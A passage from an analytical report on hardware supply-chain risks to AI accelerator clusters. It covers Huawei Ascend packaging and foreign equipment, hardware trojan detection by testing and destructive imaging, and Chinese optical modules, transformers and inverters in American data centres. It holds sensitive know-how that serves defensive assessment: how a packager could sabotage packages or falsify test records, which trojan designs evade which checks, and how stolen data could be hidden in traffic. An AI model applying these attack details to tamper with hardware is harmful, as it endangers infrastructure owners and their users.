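These roles mostly concern the memory stacks. Huawei hasn't named the company that joins those stacks to the logic dies in an Ascend, so a customer may not know which packager it is trusting. SJ Semiconductor is a reasonable guess because it works with Huawei's memory suppliers, but several companies may share the job.

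### Foreign machines and materials

Chinese packagers use many foreign machines. Epoch lists the main equipment suppliers for the bonding methods that Huawei will need when it starts stacking logic dies. Much of the same equipment is useful for HBM and interposers. Two American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials, and Japan's Tokyo Electron make the machines that etch vertical holes through the silicon and fill them with copper. Japan's DISCO makes grinders that thin the wafers. South Korea's Hanmi dominates the market for machines that bond HBM layers together.

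According to Epoch, export controls apply to the machines that fill the holes with copper but not to most bonding and inspection equipment. Hanmi's machines for HBM3 are restricted, but Patel and colleagues think older machines can do the job more slowly without costing much more. Chinese suppliers are trying to replace the foreign machines, and Naura introduced one for bonding dies without solder in March 2026.

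A dispute in South Korea shows how much a factory can depend on a machine supplier. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories after SK Hynix ordered machines from a competitor. Patel, Xie and Bennett thought SK Hynix might have had to stop shipping its most important products within months or even weeks. A supplier to a Chinese packager might have similar power over deliveries, but this is supply dependence rather than hardware compromise.

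Foreign inspection equipment raises a more direct security question. Epoch names KLA and Onto Innovation, both American, and Israel's Camtek as the main suppliers of machines that check bonded dies for defects. An attacker who altered the software in such a machine might get it to approve a defective package, but would still need an accomplice or another compromised machine to create the defect.

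The origin of the substrates is also unclear, because Huawei doesn't disclose who supplies them. Japanese and Taiwanese companies such as Ibiden and Unimicron make many of the large substrates in advanced chips, and China has its own manufacturers. A substrate normally contains only wiring. An attacker could in theory embed a small chip in one, but the chip would need space and power, and it could access only the signals that leave the package.

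### What a packager could alter

A packager handles finished dies, so it can't change the circuits inside them. It could replace one die with another or assemble the package badly on purpose.

Only a foundry with Huawei's design and an advanced process could make an altered logic die to replace the original. An interposer is easier to make because its wires are relatively coarse. A packager could substitute one with a hidden circuit directly on the path between processor and memory. But a normal interposer has no transistors, so an inspector who looked closely at the substitute would have an obvious reason to suspect it.

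The Ascend 950 may offer a spy a better target. The picture that Epoch discusses appears to show separate input/output dies beside the logic dies. If so, these dies handle the traffic that leaves the package, and a spy who replaced one would have a way to send data out, which an altered memory stack lacks. The replacement would still have to work at full speed and accept Huawei's firmware, so the spy would probably need the original design. The foundry that makes these dies matters more for espionage than the origin of the memory, but Huawei hasn't named it.

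Sabotage would take much less preparation. A packager could use slightly too little solder or too much heat, so that the connections broke after months of warming and cooling. It could also record a weak package as having passed its tests.

The packager may also know which customer will receive each chip, which a foundry or a memory maker often doesn't. It works near the end of the process, when Huawei may already have assigned chips to orders, and its computers may record the serial numbers in each order. One employee could then alter only a few hundred packages, all for a single cluster.

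As at SMIC, a foreign agency would have to recruit that employee in China. SJ Semiconductor and XMC are also both on the US trade blacklist, so fewer American engineers have a reason to visit. The export controls don't stop all contact, though. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, sold SJ Semiconductor more than $17 million of chips without the required licence.

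## Whether tampering would be found

Owners can't yet reliably find altered chips, which is much of the reason it matters who made them. Ordinary tests rarely expose a circuit designed to stay hidden. The best alternative is to take a die apart and compare it with the reference layout, but this destroys the die, takes a long time and has had little public testing on chips as advanced as Huawei's or Nvidia's. Huawei is better placed to do this than most chip buyers because it has the layout of its Ascend dies, whichever foundry made them.

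### Tests that leave the chip intact

Chipmakers routinely do functional testing, mainly to find manufacturing defects. A machine feeds the chip a series of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Some chips also contain circuits that test themselves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) concludes that these self-tests are good at finding defects but not trojans.

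A trojan can pass functional testing because it can stay inactive until it receives a trigger. Suppose a hidden circuit acts only when one particular 64-bit number passes through it. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers, so a tester that tried a billion random ones every second for an hour would have about a 1 in 5 million chance of finding the trigger. Functional testing is more useful against a change that is always active, such as an arithmetic unit that gives wrong answers.

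Engineers can also look for a trojan's physical side effects. Extra circuitry draws some current even before it is triggered, and it can slow the signals on any wire it touches. Engineers measure the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or signal delays and compare them with those of a chip known to be clean. But if a foundry altered the masks, every chip of that design has the same trojan, so there is no clean chip for comparison. To check for this, engineers can measure a few chips and then take them apart to confirm that they were clean.

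Noise is harder to overcome, because even two untampered chips from the same wafer differ slightly. In *R2D2*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) say these differences can mask a small enough trojan, which they call a fundamental limitation, and that the problem gets worse with newer processes. The trojan in their test chip took up less than three millionths of the area. A logic die from the Ascend 910C has about 11 times that chip's area and far smaller transistors, so the same circuit would take up a much smaller share of it. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) also notes that side-channel measurements become less sensitive as circuits grow.

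Some researchers are trying to detect tampering without a clean chip to compare against. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) proposes building electromagnetic sensors into the chip itself, and *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) also aims to avoid that comparison. Huawei could design such sensors into a future Ascend, but a customer can't add them to a finished Nvidia chip.

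X-rays could in theory check every chip without damaging it, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator as their source or can't show enough detail.

### Taking a die apart

For now, examining a circuit closely means destroying it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describes the usual steps. A laboratory removes the package with acid or a milling machine. It often cuts through one die to learn how thick each layer is and what it contains. It then strips the layers from another die one at a time, by polishing, etching or bombarding them with ions, and photographs each layer with an electron microscope.

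One photograph covers only a tiny area, so a layer can take up to 1,000 of them, according to *CRESS* (2026). Software stitches these into a single map, and other software then identifies the transistors, wires and vias (the small vertical connections between layers). An inspector who has the reference layout only has to look for differences from it, while one who doesn't has to work out what the whole circuit does.

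Mistakes at one step carry over to the next. Dust hides features, and uneven polishing can remove part of a layer before anyone photographs it. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still lists image quality, noise and complex structures as obstacles to identifying features accurately.

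### The 2023 test on four chips

The most useful public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four real chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, and their design files. The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files instead, making ten changes per chip at random positions. Some changes made the chip appear to have an extra logic cell where the design called for filler, and others made it appear that one cell had replaced another. A "blue team" then had to find the differences between the chips and the altered files without knowing where they were.

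The blue team photographed only the lowest layer of each chip. It milled through the package from behind and etched away the silicon, which exposed the cells without stripping the wiring above them.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
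| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and dust or debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and quotes Puschner as saying the results give cause for "cautious optimism".

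That seems fair for these chips, but the test was easier than a real inspection. The red team placed its changes at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose changes that are hardest to see. The blue team also looked only at the lowest layer, so the study doesn't show whether the team would have noticed a change to the wiring above.

### From 28 nm to an Ascend die

The study's four processes range from 90 to 28 nm, a factor of about three. Going from 28 to 7 nm is a further factor of four, so the gap between the study's newest chip and an Ascend die is larger than the whole range the study covered. Process names correspond only loosely to actual dimensions, but transistors also changed shape between 28 and 7 nm, from flat to the fins used in SMIC's and TSMC's 7 nm-class processes.

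Public research barely covers advanced chips. Most of the work on taking chips apart that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed concerns processes between 180 and 28 nm. Only four papers deal with fin transistors, and none with the design now replacing them. They write that current processes "cannot be properly verified", though they cite an earlier survey for this, and their review left out papers specifically about trojans. They also tried to reproduce the key results of the 30 papers with published tools or data, and succeeded with seven.

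Commercial laboratories have measured features at 7 nm, but only in a few slices of each chip, and an inspector looking for a trojan has to examine the whole chip.

The 2023 figures give a rough idea of how much work that would be. Photographing the 28 nm chip's 0.96 mm² region of interest took 36 hours. At the same speed, a 400 mm² die from an Ascend 950 would take about 15,000 hours, or 20 months. Twenty microscopes could finish in a month. Smaller features need closer images, so the real time could be much longer, although specialised microscopes are faster. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per square millimetre, one person would need more than 400 hours to check about 150,000 of them at ten seconds each.

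This is expensive but not impossible for a company of Huawei's size. It could save time by starting with the circuits that handle encryption keys, firmware and outgoing data, which a spy would most want to alter, but if it stopped there, it would miss changes elsewhere.

Better software might improve accuracy. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the 2023 images and compared cells by the exact positions of their vias. Their method found all 40 changes, including the three the blue team had missed, but it raised more false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

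Dorschel and colleagues also found that in all four chips, some cells with different functions look almost or exactly alike from behind, which better software can't fix. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none. They expect still more look-alikes on newer processes. That prediction rests on four sets of cells, only one of them at 28 nm, but if it is right, sharper images of an Ascend die would not be enough.

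A designer can prevent this by not using the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded them from a small 28 nm processor design, its area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. Huawei could exclude these cells from future Ascends, but not from the dies that TSMC has already made.

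No published study appears to have compared a leading AI accelerator with its reference layout. Recent work on accelerators has taken other approaches. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) uses an accelerator as its case study, and *ShadowScope* (2025) monitors GPUs through signals like those described above.

### Trojans that researchers built to escape detection

Two well-known demonstrations show how an attacker might avoid particular methods.

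Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can tamper with a chip without adding circuitry, by changing the dopants in a few existing transistors. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Changing them can alter what a circuit does while its wires and outlines look the same. The researchers applied this to a design based on Intel's random number generator, which computers use to create encryption keys. The altered version would have produced keys that an attacker could guess, yet it passed the generator's self-test and a standard set of randomness tests.

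They thought such changes would be extremely difficult to see. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, reported that an electron microscope could distinguish all four relevant combinations of dopants in a test chip based on the same principle. However, the inspector has to photograph a layer that can require up to 16 times as many images as a wiring layer. If a wiring layer took a month, this one could take more than a year.

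Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, instead added a very small circuit to empty space in a processor's layout. The circuit uses analogue electronics to respond to a rare pattern of activity that a conventional digital trojan would need hundreds of logic gates to recognise. They had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked without being triggered by a varied set of ordinary programs. They claimed that it would also escape detection by power and timing measurements, though in their summary they wrote only that the results "suggest" it evades known defences.

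Hou and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, designed a monitor for this kind of trojan. It counts how often certain signals change and raises an alarm if one changes unusually often. In a simulation, the monitor stopped the attack before it took effect. SMIC then made a test chip containing both the trojan and the monitor, on an old 130 nm process. The monitor takes up very little space, but it watches only the signals its designers chose and catches only trojans with this type of trigger. A dishonest foundry might also try to disable the monitor, though this would be harder because its parts are scattered across the chip.

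Photographs would probably reveal the analogue trojan too, since the 2023 blue team found all 16 cells that the red team had added in place of filler.

| Demonstration | What it avoids | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dopants | Ordinary images, self-tests | Images that show dopants |
| Small analogue circuit | Functional tests, probably power and timing measurements | Images of the die, a monitor on the chip |
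| Look-alike cells | Images taken from behind | Tests if the change is always active, possibly images that show dopants |

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off behind this pattern. A more elaborate trigger hides a trojan better from tests but usually needs more circuitry, which makes it easier to see. They argue that dopant changes allow only simple triggers, so testing is more likely to find them. Becker's random number generator is a partial exception, because it needed no trigger and still passed its tests. A thorough inspector would therefore need both tests and images.

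Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had found a real hardware trojan and that all the examples came from universities. Because detection methods are so limited, the lack of findings is weak evidence that none existed.

### How many dies to inspect

Inspection destroys the die, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If a share p of the dies contains a trojan and the inspector examines n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one altered die is

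P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that inspection never misses a trojan. Each die is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n dies in the sample are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of dies altered | Dies to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an attacker altered 1 percent of Huawei's dies, Huawei would have to destroy and inspect about 300 to be fairly sure of finding an altered one. At the imaging speed above, one microscope would take about 500 years to photograph all 300 completely. Ten microscopes could photograph one square millimetre of each die in about seven weeks, but Huawei would have to guess which square millimetre to photograph.

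A change in the masks is much easier to find because it affects every die printed with them, so p is 100 percent and one good inspection could suffice. If a mask carries two copies of the die, however, an attacker could alter only one. Two dies chosen at random would then have a 75 percent chance of including an altered one, but an inspector who took one die from each position on the mask would be certain to have one.

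Sampling every batch also helps when an attacker has altered only some of them. Suppose Huawei received 100 equal batches, one of which was made with a second, altered set of masks. A hundred dies picked at random would have a 63 percent chance of including an altered one, while a sample of one die from each batch would be certain to include one. Sampling by batch requires records of which batch each die came from, which Huawei may not have for dies it bought through Sophgo.

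The required sample size also depends on the assumption that inspection never misses an altered die. If an inspector recognised one only half the time, with each attempt independent, the 1 percent case would need 598 dies instead of 299. The attempts wouldn't be independent with a look-alike cell, because the same camera would miss the same change in every die, so a larger sample wouldn't help.

Huawei could use SMIC's rejected dies for much of this. It could also use accelerators that failed in working clusters, which would be especially useful if Huawei suspected sabotage, because they would be more likely to include altered chips.

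### Who has the reference layout

The studies above compare chips with design files but do not discuss which countries' companies have those files, so the points below about Huawei and Nvidia are inferences.

Huawei can check the Ascend dies from both TSMC and SMIC against its layouts. The two foundries have different design rules, so each needs a separate layout, but Huawei should have both. One careful inspection of each design would make a simple mask change risky for the foundry or anyone inside it.

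Checking a chip against its layout wouldn't help Huawei detect changes made to the design before it reached the foundry, and it might also miss an altered cell library. The 2023 team used the layout to identify which type of cell belonged in each place, then compared cells of the same type on the chip. If a foundry altered every copy of a cell in the same way, the copies would still match. To detect the change, Huawei would need a trustworthy drawing of the cell's interior, which normally comes from the foundry.

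Nvidia can check TSMC's work in the same way, but Nvidia's customers have to rely on its checks. That may be reasonable for an American customer, but a Chinese customer that suspects Nvidia of cooperating with Washington gains little from its inspections.

A Chinese laboratory could instead buy the same Nvidia model in several countries, take the dies apart and look for differences. This could expose a version made specially for China. It would not expose a trojan in every copy, although an attacker who put one there would also be putting it into American clusters. The comparison is harder for the H20, which Nvidia sold only in China, unless it uses the same die as a chip sold elsewhere.

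Foreign HBM presents much the same problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix have the layouts and Huawei doesn't. Most of a memory die is one small pattern repeated billions of times, so an inspector without the layout might still notice an odd cell. But the base die, where a trojan would be most useful, is less regular. Huawei could compare base dies from different batches, but smuggled stacks come without reliable records of their origin, so Huawei would not know whether it had sampled every batch.

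Neither Huawei nor Nvidia is publicly known to inspect finished dies for trojans in this way, though either may do so privately. Karadağ and colleagues write that because the equipment costs millions of dollars, the method is used mainly in national security and supply-chain assurance. At least one government agency, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, has shown interest by taking part in the 2023 study.

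Having the layout helps Huawei find tampering only if it checks its dies against it. An attacker who doesn't know whether Huawei does this may still hesitate, which gives Huawei some protection even if it never opens a die.

### What a cluster's owner could notice

After installing the chips, owners can also limit what a trojan can do and watch for signs of it. There is little public evidence on how well this works against an altered accelerator, so most of this assessment is reasoning from how clusters operate.

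Isolation works best against theft. If a training cluster has no connection to the internet, or can contact only a short list of known addresses, a trojan has no easy way to send data out. If the cluster needs a connection, the owner can record all outgoing traffic and investigate anything that no program should have sent. The recording should run on separate equipment, preferably from another supplier, because a compromised network card could conceal its own traffic.

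A careful spy would hide stolen data in normal-looking traffic and would have to send it slowly. At 1,000 bytes a second, sending two terabytes of model weights would take 63 years, but sending a 32-byte encryption key would take a fraction of a second. That key could be enough to give the spy another way into the system.

Isolation does less to stop people inside the building. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes an attack in which someone with physical access extracts a whole model by reading the unencrypted traffic between a server's processor and its accelerator. A component hidden on the circuit board might do the same. Encrypting that link would help, provided the chips at both ends were uncompromised.

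Isolation also does not stop sabotage set off by a timer or by a trigger in the cluster's own data. The owner would have to notice wrong results, for example by repeating a small share of the calculations on other chips. If a trojan corrupts 300 calculations and the owner repeats a random 1 percent of all calculations, the sampling formula again gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one corrupted result.

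The repeat has to run on a chip without the same trojan. A chip of the same model from another batch may be enough if the attacker altered only some batches. If the change is in the masks, the owner needs a chip of a different design. Different designs round numbers slightly differently, so small discrepancies would be hard to interpret. A Chinese developer with both Nvidia and Ascend chips could at least look for large discrepancies. Few American developers would have an Ascend, but they could use chips from AMD or Google.

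## What American clusters depend on, compared part by part

An American developer that buys Nvidia chips gets its most capable parts from the United States and friendly countries, and many of its simpler ones from China. Chinese companies make most of the world's optical modules, and American data centres also contain Chinese circuit boards, cooling equipment and transformers. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone altered one of these parts to attack an American AI cluster.

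### From Nvidia's design to the server

Nvidia designs its accelerators mainly in the United States, and TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan but doesn't govern it, so it can't tell TSMC's factories there what to do. Beijing has a little more influence over Nvidia, which employs engineers in China.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 percent of the world's HBM and America's Micron makes the rest, according to Rhodium Group. SK Hynix also has a large plant for conventional memory in the Chinese city of Wuxi, which gives Beijing some hold over the company, though not over the Korean factories that make its HBM. For HBM4, the generation used with Nvidia's Rubin chips, SK Hynix has TSMC make the base die. A cluster's owner now has to trust TSMC for part of the memory too, and TSMC's processes allow a more complicated hidden circuit.

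TSMC and other Taiwanese companies do most of the packaging. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build many of the servers, as do American companies such as Dell and Supermicro.

Chinese suppliers are more common at this stage. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) names Victory Giant as a supplier of circuit boards to American technology companies, and Lingyi iTech and Feilong as more recent suppliers of liquid cooling. It gives no market shares, so it doesn't show how widely these parts are used. It also says that the controllers for cooling, power distribution and fire suppression come from a small number of vendors with opaque supply chains.

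The chips mounted on a circuit board are better places to hide something than the bare board, which is mostly wiring. Harris and Harris report that every Nvidia DGX server, the company's own-brand system, contains a management controller from Taiwan's ASPEED. Newer Blackwell systems put the controller on a replaceable module, which should make it easier to switch suppliers. Harris and Harris also warn that ASPEED has begun to use processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard in which Chinese companies have invested heavily, and that these cores have had little security scrutiny. That is a reason to examine the cores, but outsiders can examine an open design more easily than a closed one.

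### Optical modules

Chinese companies have their strongest position in optical modules, also called transceivers. Estimates of their share vary because they measure different things:

- Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that they supply about two thirds of all units.
- TrendForce expects them to have about 56 percent of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Suppliers that serve North America, including the two largest Chinese companies, have about 46 percent.
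- Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026) reports that those two companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, hold over 60 percent of the market for modules that carry 800 gigabits a second or more.

These figures count companies by nationality, and some of the companies' factories are outside China, in countries such as Thailand. Modules sold under an American brand can also be made by Chinese companies. Nvidia doesn't make its own modules, and Innolight and Eoptolink supply roughly 60 percent of its 800-gigabit ones, according to Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*. Fusion sells components, so its estimate deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Caixin's.

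In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve electronic equipment before companies can import or sell it, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers. Officials said they wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*.

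Quinn gives the most detailed reply in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. A module contains a laser, a signal processor that cleans up the electrical signal, and a small controller that sets the laser and communicates with the network switch. The module turns bits into light and back without interpreting them. Quinn argues that a compromised module could scramble the traffic but couldn't read it, store it or send it anywhere, because cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. The module also has no management connection to the outside.

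The size of the data supports part of this argument. An 800-gigabit module passes two terabytes, roughly the weights of a very large model, in 20 seconds, and its controller has far too little memory to store them. The argument about encryption is less certain. Quinn quotes Microsoft as saying it encrypts all Azure traffic within and between regions by default, but an owner would need to confirm that this includes the links between accelerators during training. Even if those links were unencrypted, a spy would need a way to get the data out of the building.

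Quinn thinks a module could pass malware to the switch only through an existing bug in the software that reads the module's memory, and knows of no documented case. Quinn accepts that a module could still cause disruption.

A single faulty module would do little harm, since technicians routinely replace failed ones, so a saboteur would want thousands to fail together. If 60,000 of a cluster's 100,000 modules had been altered and all stopped at once, 50 technicians taking five minutes per module would need 100 hours to replace them, provided they had enough spares.

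Making all the modules stop at once would be difficult, however. Nobody can send a command from outside to a module that has no external connection. If each module were instead set to fail after a certain number of operating hours, those installed in different months would fail in different months. The maker could hide a trigger in a firmware update, but the cluster's operator decides when to install it and could test it on a few modules first.

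Innolight would also put its own business at risk by tampering with its products. It sells to Google and Nvidia as well as to Huawei and Alibaba, and 90 percent of its 2025 revenue came from outside China, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). Altering a standard product would endanger Chinese clusters too. But large customers often order their own versions, and a change to one of those would be much easier to aim at an American company. Innolight might also have little choice, because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

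Some opposition to the ban is about supply. The general counsel of a trade association for the big cloud companies warned that AI chips "could just sit there" without transceivers to connect them, according to BolNews' *Microsoft Opposes US Ban on Chinese AI Data Center Parts*. The association's members would have to pay for the disruption, while American suppliers would gain from a ban. Shares in one of them, Coherent, rose 17 percent in the week of the first report. Neither side's commercial interest is evidence of whether the modules are safe.

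Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) doubted in August that the FCC would ban the modules, partly because the administration had exempted them from tariffs a year earlier. By 18 November the administration planned to go ahead with the ban despite lobbying by Amazon, Google and Meta, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). But the FCC was considering a limit of 3.2 terabits a second. BolNews reports that modules of that speed won't be widely available until 2028, and that the ban might take full effect in 2029.

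A ban on those terms would leave millions of Chinese modules in American data centres. Beijing did something similar when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 but let private companies keep the chips they already had. Neither government has acted as if it had found a working backdoor.

### Transformers, inverters and Colossus

The best-documented Chinese equipment at a leading American AI site is at Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Tennessee. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* found customs records of at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers to an xAI affiliate. The shipments totalled 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages, and some of the transformers could handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amps. xAI also bought transformers from Hyosung Hico, a South Korean company. It did not reply to Oligarch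 Watch's questions.

The records show that xAI bought the transformers but contain no evidence of tampering. Oligarch Watch relies on other sources to claim that the transformers are dangerous, and those sources are weaker than its headline suggests.

One of them is Harris and Harris, who write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". The only source they link to for this is a story by CBN News, an American Christian broadcaster, and they publish no technical finding.

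In 2019 American authorities seized a Chinese transformer on its way to a substation in Colorado, a well-known case that has encouraged such claims. Their reasons remain classified, so outsiders can't tell whether they found something, suspected something or wanted a transformer to study. A 2021 report by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, assessed what could happen and called Chinese transformers in the grid a cyber vulnerability risk.

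Oligarch Watch also describes the AI developer Anthropic as acknowledging the risks of Chinese electronics in AI infrastructure, but the sentence it quotes is narrower. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report about electricity supply, says people have periodically identified "backdoors" in "energy components produced in China". Its footnote cites only a Reuters article of May 2025 about communication devices in Chinese inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current the grid uses.

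Reuters reported that unnamed people found undocumented devices, such as cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. This is the most specific claim about power equipment, and a hidden radio could let somebody bypass a firewall. The report didn't establish who put the devices there or why, and it concerned solar and battery equipment, not transformers. Data centres that use large batteries to smooth their power supply may have similar inverters.

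The three warnings about Colossus's transformers are therefore not independent findings about transformers. Oligarch Watch draws on Anthropic and on Harris and Harris, and Anthropic draws on Reuters reporting about inverters.

A transformer is also a poor place to hide a backdoor. Its main parts are an iron core, copper windings and oil, which cannot receive commands. Only the attached electronics can, such as temperature sensors and the controller that adjusts the voltage. An engineer can open the control box, look for a radio, disconnect the box from the network or replace it with one from another supplier, but cannot do any of this with a circuit inside a chip.

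The FCC seems to apply similar reasoning to inverters. Its Covered List names equipment it will no longer authorise, and the entry for inverters covers only those that connect to the grid and have, or can accept, a component for remote communication or control. Arnold & Porter explains this scope in *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) and expects the government to use the same list for any ban on transceivers.

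China may be able to switch off a data centre's power equipment without having made it. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies for at least five years. The American Security Project says that one group, Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside the network of a small electric utility in Massachusetts. This evidence is much stronger than anything published about transformers, but it concerns break-ins over networks, which replacing every Chinese transformer would not have prevented.

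### How much weight the Gladstone AI report can bear

The most influential case that America is seriously exposed is an April 2025 report by Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers, data centre builders and staff at AI companies. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel.

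These methods are good for learning what experienced attackers would try. They are less useful for establishing how many sites contain an altered part, because nobody took equipment apart and reported what was inside. The redactions keep readers from checking many claims, but there is a sound reason for them, since some passages describe vulnerabilities that are cheap to exploit.

Harris and Harris say that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. The details are redacted, but this seems to be a physical attack from outside rather than a hardware compromise, because they discuss it under physical security and quote a former special forces operator on a "strike" that would destroy a key component. The connection with China would be supply dependence, since the replacement part might come from there and they expect Chinese suppliers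 to let delivery times lengthen in a race between the two countries.

Harris and Harris also told Perrigo about two incidents they had learned of from officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers unsuccessfully targeted a component whose loss would have closed a site for months. Harris and Harris didn't name the companies, the component or the attackers, and neither incident, as Perrigo describes it, involved hardware altered before delivery.

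OpenAI told Perrigo that allegations about weak security at the company appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought many problems remained and noted that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia. Both were mainly discussing network security.

Harris and Harris are more convincing when they argue that screening can't fully protect an owner against a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control everything from mining to installation. No American or Chinese cluster meets that standard.

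### The disputed Supermicro story

The most famous and most contested allegation of hardware tampering in American data centres came from Bloomberg in October 2018. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made for Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon were among the companies affected.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" them. Supermicro later said an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021.

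The denials carry some weight because they were specific, and public companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors. The lack of physical evidence matters more. A chip added to a board is much easier to find than a trojan inside a die, since an inspector can compare the board with its design drawings or an older board. Bloomberg described a campaign that reached many companies, so there should have been plenty of boards to examine, but eight years later nobody has publicly produced one with such a chip.

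Bloomberg's Supermicro story is an unproven allegation and shouldn't count as a known case of Chinese tampering. The attack it describes is technically plausible, though, and the NSA has added implants to network equipment in transit. Quinn writes that no hidden implant in any commercial computing hardware has been publicly confirmed, which is slightly overstated if such hardware includes the equipment the NSA intercepted.

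### The same parts in Huawei's clusters

A fair comparison also has to include the equipment around the accelerators in Chinese clusters. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's equivalent connects 72 chips in one rack, according to Epoch AI. Huawei says the successor to the CloudMatrix 384, the Atlas 950, will connect 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets.

This makes Huawei's systems more dependent on optical links. Quinn explains that data centres use copper cables within a rack, because copper needs far less power than fibre, and use fibre between racks. Nvidia's 72 chips can therefore exchange data over copper, while Huawei must use fibre for much of the same traffic. Huawei's system also uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, according to Rhodium Group, so it needs more power equipment.

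Huawei can mostly buy both from Chinese companies. Innolight is one of its optical module suppliers. But Counterpoint points out that Chinese module makers rely on signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and on American and Japanese lasers. The US government has authority over Broadcom and Marvell, so it might have a way into Chinese networks through their chips. An altered signal processor would have the same limits as an altered module, and Broadcom and Marvell also sell to American customers. Some modules have no signal processor, and Huawei could choose those instead.

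A spy could gain more by compromising the host processors and switch chips, because much of a cluster's data passes through them. Huawei designs its own switch chips and Kunpeng host processors. It is less clear who makes these chips, because SemiAnalysis and TSMC disagree about whether TSMC made some of them.

An American Nvidia cluster gets its host processors from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, and its switch chips from Nvidia or Broadcom. American companies design all of these chips, and TSMC makes many of them. A Chinese owner of Nvidia servers usually gets American host processors and switch chips too, and so has to trust several American companies besides Nvidia.

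### The comparison

The table compares a Chinese cluster built on Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese cluster built on Nvidia chips, and an American cluster built on Nvidia chips, each in its owner's country. The rival is the United States for the first two and China for the third. "Authority" means the rival's government can legally give the company orders. "Influence" means the rival's government can only ask, or put pressure on the company or an allied government. The last entry in each cell shows whether the owner could find a change.

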